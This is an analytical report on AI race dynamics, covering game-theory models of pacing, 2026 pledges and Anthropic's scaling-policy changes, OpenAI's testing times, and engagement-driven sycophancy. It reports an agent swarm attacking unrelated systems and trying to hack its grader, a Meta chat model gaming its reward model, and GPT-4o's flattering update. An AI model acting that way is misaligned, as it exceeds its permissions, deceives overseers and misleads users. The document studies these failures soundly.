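This is a prisoner's dilemma, since A does better by racing whatever B does. But the firms in the model can respond to each other, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. If B paces only for as long as A does, A cannot get the 0.42 for racing alone, because B would start racing too. A's choice is then between 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so it paces.

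But if A expects B to race regardless, A does best to race too. Fudenberg and Koh simulate a firm with a small lead that slows down for such a rival and resumes racing once the rival has caught up. The firm earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss is only 1.5%, and two level firms would earn 16% more by pacing together than by racing together, but the leading firm still has no reason to slow down if its rival will race anyway.

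Profits, risks and technology are the same in both outcomes, and only the firms' expectations of each other differ. So companies racing in the middle region may be doing so only because each expects the others to, and we can't conclude that their situation forced them to race or that they wanted to.

Higher risk, faster progress in safety, and firms that care more about future profits all favour pacing. In the model, the only harm firms consider from a disaster is their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to the public would find pacing easier to sustain, so the limits of the regions depend partly on what developers value.

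Firms can also wait too long to slow down. Technology above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so firms far above it must pause for a long time before they are safe. With the numbers above, two equally advanced firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about a ninth of the average time to disaster. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

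### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals may not know how far ahead a company is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability earns nothing, causes no danger and stays hidden. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both have the same top speed.

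Pacing is impossible when risk is low and possible when risk is high, however long the lag. In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest lag that works is about 0.6 units of time, a little over half the average time to disaster in an all-out race. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, faster news can only help here, because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats.

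Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use the information to judge how much safety they must give up to win, but not to catch a rival breaking an agreement.

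### One firm slowing alone

If only one company slows down, the effect depends on what its rivals do next, and the models differ on this.

In Gan's example of three racing companies, one company follows the common rule without the others and cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%. Its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three. One company's restraint thus achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. Most of that comes from the danger the company itself no longer adds, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed at all.

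The rivals slow down because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, up from one in three, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they also have a reason to hurry, because a head start changes the odds most when the odds are close to even. For a small act of restraint, the size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. With *N* companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each company keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is less. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and Gan assumes a ratio of exactly 3. With four, it must be more than 8 times. A company with many rivals therefore has less reason to expect them to follow its example.

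In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced technology creates danger, so a company that is behind does not directly improve safety by slowing down. It may even reduce safety, because they find that a leader is less willing to wait for a follower that takes longer to catch up. When the leader slows down, the result depends on the region. At low risk, if the firms are tied at the threshold, there is no equilibrium in which both pace permanently. In the middle region, the follower may catch up and then pace, in which case one firm's decision makes both permanently safe, or it may keep racing and take the lead. If stopping is final, a firm that stops alone has to rely on its rival finding out and stopping too before there is a disaster.

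Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, which bind a firm to a course it might later want to abandon, can improve welfare in some environments. In their model, a firm under less pressure from a rival could move resources from speed to safety. Gan rules out this response by holding safety research fixed.

Two assumptions explain most of the disagreement. The first concerns whether dangers add up across companies. If each company might lose control of its own systems, they do, and any company that slows down removes some of the danger. If disaster instead comes when someone first builds a sufficiently capable system, only the leader's speed matters. The second assumption concerns whether rivals can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each company chooses a research share and keeps it, so none can reward restraint or punish cheating. Gan therefore concludes that a voluntary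 pledge by all three companies to stay slow would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the same pledge can hold without any law, provided the risk is high enough and the companies can see what their rivals are doing.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, which means advancing capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report 1,386 signatories.

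Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

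Both reasons raise the estimated risk, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can move companies out of the conditions in which they can only race. Amodei also argued that extra time had become more useful. He said that when people first proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that by 2026 a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. All of this required a change only in Amodei's beliefs, not in Anthropic's commercial position or values.

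Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

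Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, which requires it to be open but not to slow down. This makes sense for a company that believes it is in an assurance game, because evaluators could show rivals that it was keeping to an agreement, and it would give up little if no agreement followed. But evaluators can reassure rivals only if the rivals learn of their findings and believe them.

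Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, soon voiced their support. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported a more mixed reaction from policymakers around the world. If the companies are in the middle region, such statements could help by changing what each expects of the others. But like Hassabis's answer at Davos, they are weak evidence of what a company would do.

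### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

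Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company would still gain just as much by hurrying. Audits could make development safer at a given speed, but companies would give up some of that safety to go faster. If every company in Gan's example raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, with the same amount of safety research, it would be 4%.

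Gan treats the audits only as a way to increase safety effort. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they could also affect speed by letting each company see that the others were not racing in secret. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a company's rivals might not learn that it is holding back, even if its auditor knows. Publishing them would make the accord more useful for pacing, even without a legal limit on speed.

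### From a voluntary accord to a speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and general pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build such AI first.

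Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit to itself, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait it proposes for everyone is four to six times as long. The models predict this behavior from a company that wants to slow down but fears losing its place, though critics could also call it hypocrisy. Racing companies in Gan's model likewise demand far more safety in return for a month's delay than the common rule does.

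By early December, companies had agreed to more checks but not to a common speed. The six companies in the accord were due to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls were due by the end of January (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Amodei's speed limit was still only a proposal. It had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026), although Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

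### Who gains from a common rule

Some critics object mainly to letting the companies decide how to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

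Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors, and large fines back them up. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the company's funders match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the funders. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. This is a serious problem for pacing as well as safety, because rivals have no reason to trust a report from evaluators whom the company controls.

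David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Established companies can often afford to comply with new rules more easily than newcomers, so they may welcome rules that protect them from competition.

A company may also sincerely want a rule that binds it. In the payoff table above, both firms would prefer a rule that made them pace, even if they cared only about profit, because each would get 0.40 instead of 0.34. A company's support for regulation therefore doesn't prove that it is public-spirited, as Bueno de Mesquita also concluded. But a rule that benefits the company may still be good for the public.

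Rules for slowing down differ in how they affect the companies' relative positions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower catches up, so the leader loses its lead. Gan's common rule delays every company equally and keeps their relative positions the same. Amodei's version is closer to Gan's, since the September essay promises developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading company would find such a rule easier to accept, but the companies behind it would have more reason to suspect the leader's motives.

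## How commercial competition acts on AI companies

The race models in the last two sections treat the prize as a single sum that someone wins at the end. Real companies earn it quarter by quarter and have to spend much of it in advance. Anthropic's accounts, which the company had to publish before it could sell shares to the public, show how this works. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October and updated a week later with third-quarter results.

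### From a better model to the next one

Commercial competition pushes AI forward through a cycle. A company with a better model wins customers. It spends their payments, along with money from investors who expect further revenue, on computing power, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The company uses some of this computing power to serve customers and some to train a better model, which wins more customers.

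*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.956 billion, more than twelve times the figure for a year earlier. Customers who were already paying a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. Around 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the previous twelve months.

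Better models probably explain much of Anthropic's revenue growth, since it slowed when the company's models disappointed. Revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to several models that users disliked and the strength of Astra, a rival model from OpenAI, as reasons for the slowdown. One quarter isn't enough evidence to be sure. Some observers attribute the slowdown to seasonal effects, and a company growing this fast usually slows as it gets bigger.

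Investors supply the rest of the money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public and had $131 billion on hand. In the November IPO, investors paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to figures from Anthropic (2026). The IPO was already a record at $81.3 billion, before the banks took up an option on more shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

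Anthropic warned these investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a catastrophe on that scale would ruin investors whether or not they owned the shares, so even those who believe the warning have little reason to pay less for the shares. Tan's argument about rival developers follows the same reasoning.

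Much of the computing power belongs to larger technology companies. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total, as much as $740 billion, is about 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025. Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet's Google also sells computing power to Anthropic, which has committed to buying about $121.3 billion worth, so Google earns money from a company whose models compete with its own.

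Computing power improves models partly through training and partly through experiments to find better methods. AI systems now do a growing share of this research. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", the point where AI improves itself, as Anthropic's core business plan. If it works, each model will help build the next one directly, without the company first having to earn the money from customers.

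### How growth becomes an obligation

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion for computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Rijo reports that the short-term computing power cost much more than the same amount would have under a multi-year contract. A company can therefore pay less for computing power by committing to it for years, but it gives up flexibility.

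By early November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion over roughly the next two decades, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Within weeks the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

Whether this forces Anthropic to grow depends on when the payments fall due. Spread evenly over twenty years, $895 billion is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, so it could make the payments without growing, although they would take two thirds of its revenue. If half the total fell due in the first five years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year during those years, which is more than its current revenue.

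Fixed payments also make losing revenue dangerous. If Anthropic lost a third of its revenue, its fixed payments would take up everything it still earned, even if they were spread evenly. A company that rents its chips by the month could respond to the same loss by renting fewer. A company with fixed payments therefore has good reason to fear a rival's better model, and so to release its own sooner.

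But the commitments do not rule out a pause. Even with no revenue, the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand would cover about a year and a half of payments at the higher rate, leaving aside salaries and other costs. And a company that pauses training new models still has some revenue, because it can use the idle chips to serve customers with its existing models.

The contracts require Anthropic to pay money, and it needs more capable AI only if it can't earn that money otherwise. If every developer waited three months, customers would have no better model to switch to, and Anthropic could keep selling its current one. The commitments therefore give Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down alone, but less reason to avoid a joint slowdown. They would still be hard to meet in a long joint slowdown if Anthropic had counted on demand that only much better models would create.

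### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not carry out its pacing proposals alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the other proposals to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop. These are a critic's summaries of a long legal document, and they are probably blunter than what a company's lawyers would write.

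A prospectus is also odd evidence of what a company believes. Companies list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding it, and a warning about losing to rivals does not mean the company expects to lose. Anthropic's statements about what it plans to do by itself are more informative, because investors could hold them against it if they turned out to be false.

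The filing also shows that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to make the model harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth. The delay is evidence that competition leaves some room for caution. But safeguards against theft protect Anthropic's most valuable product as well as the public, so a company that cared only about profit might have delayed training too.

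The commercial pressure on Anthropic's leaders comes mainly from customers, suppliers and the need to raise more money. Shareholder pressure, a common explanation for corporate haste, fits Anthropic poorly. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to the first pages of the filing. Outside shareholders can sell their shares or decline to buy more, but they can't vote the founders out for moving too slowly.

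### The promise to pause

The clearest evidence that competition changes what a company will commit to is a promise that Anthropic made and later withdrew. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. Under the policy, the pause would apply "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

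Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Version | What Anthropic undertook to do if safeguards fell behind |
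|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but possibly lower the requirement if a rival had already gone ahead without them |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, and "strongly consider" pausing in other situations |

The difference matters most for AI that can automate AI research. Version 3.0 recommends that a developer of such a system show, among other things, that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have outsiders review its reports. It expects to lead the industry in such practices, but says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

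Anthropic explained the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger depends on all developers, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead.

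This is unusually direct evidence, because Anthropic itself named competition as the cause. It also said it rewrote the policy because fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid and nobody could yet specify which tests would show that a future model was dangerous. Those reasons explain why Anthropic would make its standards more flexible, but not why it would make a delay depend on what rivals do.

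However, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had not paused, so no rival had taken advantage of a pause. Anthropic changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do, and a company that expected them to follow its example could have kept the promise under the same market conditions. The argument also rests on Anthropic's belief that it is one of the responsible developers. This is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium, and any developer that holds it about itself can make the same argument.

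TIME also interviewed Chris Painter of METR, who found the change understandable but worried that without a fixed point at which development must stop, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that people make binding promises because they expect to be tempted later. By 2023 it was easy to foresee that a pause would become expensive and that rivals might not join in. A promise that lapses once those things seem likely gives little protection against them.

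In his second essay on pacing, from November, Amodei had a different emphasis, arguing that the danger from AI depends largely on its builders and the societies that govern it. This is consistent with the policy, since many people build AI and no single company controls the total risk. But a developer whose choices matter that much can also reduce the risk by being careful on its own, even if it can't eliminate it.

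### Commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could greatly speed up AI research), or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
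- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that case, Anthropic will delay its own highly capable models until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If there is strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard, for models of any capability, and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

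The rule for a company in the lead resembles the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leading company that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as much care as its lead allows. The rule about careful competitors fits the assurance game.

Neither rule covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous case in the models. If every developer adopted the appendix and all were already careful, each would have to stay careful. If none were careful, none would have to go first, so they could all race without breaking a commitment. The appendix can therefore help sustain restraint but can't start it. The 2023 promise could have started it, because it didn't depend on what other developers did.

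The standard of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence about its competitors is "clear" or "strong", and it concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. Such evidence will be rare because much of a rival's progress is hidden.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps all three commitments. It also states that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic first added a similar point in April and described that revision as mostly a clarification. A company is always free to pause, so the statement signals Anthropic's intentions to rivals and the public without committing the company to anything.

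The appendix soon mattered in practice. Under version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed also counts. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its 2 November filing that it might "imminently" meet the definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

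The policy that applied from March 2025 until February 2026 would have required stricter safeguards before Anthropic could train or deploy a model that reached a similar threshold. The present policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its competitors are demonstrably careful. A clear lead would be hard to show after a summer in which, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models gained ground on Anthropic's.

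These rules offer a partial test of whether rivals are the real cause of Anthropic's haste. If rivals are the cause, the company should slow down when it has a large and obvious lead. If it doesn't, ambition or the need for revenue would be a better explanation.

### OpenAI's clause, testing times and release dates

OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its safety rules ten months before Anthropic's change. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

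This clause shows that OpenAI regards a rival's conduct as a possible reason to lower its standards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered them. Its conditions resemble the argument in Polborn's model that a developer can catch up with a careless rival without adding to the danger. They also stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other, since each has to remain more careful than the other. But a single developer without such a rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

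The time AI companies allow for testing is better evidence that competition affects them. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's new o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People who knew the process blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

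The comparison fits a competitive explanation, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 before ChatGPT drew the rest of the industry into public competition, but it does not prove one. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and a newer model may also need less work if testers already know its predecessors well. Isolating the effect of rivals would require comparing similar models that faced different amounts of competition, and no one has published such a comparison.

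A launch deadline shortened the safety tests of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reports that staff squeezed the tests into a single week to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen, and sent out invitations to the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which makes a competitive motive plausible but isn't enough to establish it.

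Competition can lead an AI company to release a nearly finished model sooner without speeding up the underlying research, so release dates are easy to misread. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is good evidence that competition caused the change in timing. An earlier release gives the public a capability sooner, leaves less time for checks, and may prompt rivals to do the same.

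Other cases are closer to coincidence. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. A company can't build a frontier model in ten days, and OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said the model had been in development for many months. The alarm may have helped with the launch, as Simo acknowledged, but it did not prompt OpenAI to build the model. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at the same hour until Anthropic moved its announcement forward by 15 minutes, so the companies were competing for attention, which made neither model more capable.

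### Whether buyers reward safety

If customers preferred safer models, competition could push companies towards caution. Amodei has argued that companies can compete on safety and still succeed commercially, and Anthropic grew very quickly while presenting itself as a careful developer. But its customers may have chosen it because its models write good code. The slowdown over the summer suggests that many of them will spend less when quality drops.

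Buyers have the most reason to pay for safety that protects them. A business loses money if an AI agent deletes its files or leaks its data, so it will prefer a supplier whose agents do this less often. The business gains much less from precautions against a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Competition can therefore make products more reliable while doing little to reduce the catastrophic risks that developers say they fear.

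Insurers could correct this by charging reckless developers more. But according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. If so, developers' premiums would not reflect the full danger.

Some customers may penalise restraint. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that some start-ups that buy the two companies' models were worried when the companies spoke of slowing down in September 2026. Worry is weaker evidence than lost sales, and if every developer slowed down, these customers would have no better supplier to switch to. Anthropic also warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when it refused to allow certain military uses, could deter other buyers.

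The Chinese company Moonshot is the best example of a developer that gave up some capability for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and users can remove many safeguards added after training, so leaving out the dangerous material was one of the few precautions likely to last.

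Moonshot's choice shows that a company in a crowded market can accept a worse score on a test that rivals also take. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it could have made over its previous model, which had scored 33%, and most customers never use the ability being tested. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among downloadable models on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had made its model less useful to hackers but showed no sign of slowing the development of the next one.

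## Product design that aims at engagement

A business can check whether the code an AI model writes runs, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel can judge the answer by little except how it feels to read. Companies that serve hundreds of millions of such people track their engagement instead. Critics claim that focusing on engagement trains models to please people in ways that harm them, and that the pursuit of users speeds up the AI race. The evidence is good for the first claim but much weaker for the second.

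### From a usage target to a model's behaviour

Companies rarely explain how usage figures shape their models. Meta is an exception. Its AI characters chat with people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how they tuned the models behind them. They repeated four steps:

1. Choose a measure. Meta used "breadth", the average share of a test week in which a user chatted at all, and "depth", how much people chatted if they did.
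2. Train on approval. A week's usage figures can't show which sentence to change, so paid annotators compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chat model then trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly.
3. Compare versions on users. In an A/B test, a random 10% of users get the new version for a week while another 10% keep the old one.
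4. Keep the version that scores better, collect its conversations and start again.

Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions this way, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

The twelfth version of Meta's chat model failed. The reward model scored its replies to users above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but real users chatted 2.9% less deeply. The chat model had learned to write replies that scored well, partly by using more emojis, rather than replies that people liked. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Testing with real users catches this kind of mistake, but it can't catch replies that users like but that harm them, because it also measures what users like.

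Nie and colleagues also tried to predict users' own thumbs-up ratings. They found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging compliments, so a model trained on these ratings learns to flatter. Users seldom give one to a clarifying question, so the model also learns to write a long answer when it should ask what the user meant. For these reasons, Meta used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

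### How a small weight can change which answer wins

Suppose a company scores answers by their quality plus a weight, *w*, times the approval they win from users:

| | Quality | Approval | Reward if *w* = 0.2 | Reward if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Candid answer** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| **Flattering answer** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The flattering answer is 0.1 worse in quality and 0.4 better in approval, so it scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. When *w* is 0.3, the worse answer scores higher even though quality counts more than three times as much as approval.

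Training can turn this narrow win into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard mathematical description, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward for the answer is *r*, and β is how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. If β is 100, a model that flattered 10% of the time before training will flatter 1.5% of the time afterwards when *w* is 0.2 and 45% when *w* is 0.3.

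Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief exactly when answers that agree with the belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. This average gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers. They trace the difference to the people who compare answers, who may favour agreement. In their experiments such differences were common, and training on them shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, so a company that knows about the problem has a way to correct it.

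Developers can make a model flatter users without intending to. An engineer who raises the weight *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 may only want to listen to users more. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users saw sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep people coming back. Observers can't infer the motive from a model's behaviour, since the same weight produces the same flattery whatever the motive. But a company that learns what the weight does and leaves it in place has chosen to accept the flattery.

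### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

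OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This corresponds to an increase in *w* in the example above.

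OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed only the new reward, which would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The model did well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

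By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

Neither account mentions a rival or a deadline, so the episode is better evidence about training on approval than about racing. Flattering responses scored well, but people decided to trust the scores over their colleagues' doubts. The quick reversal suggests that blatant flattery is bad for business. Milder flattery might have stayed, since the users in the A/B test liked what they saw.

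### Experiments on training for approval

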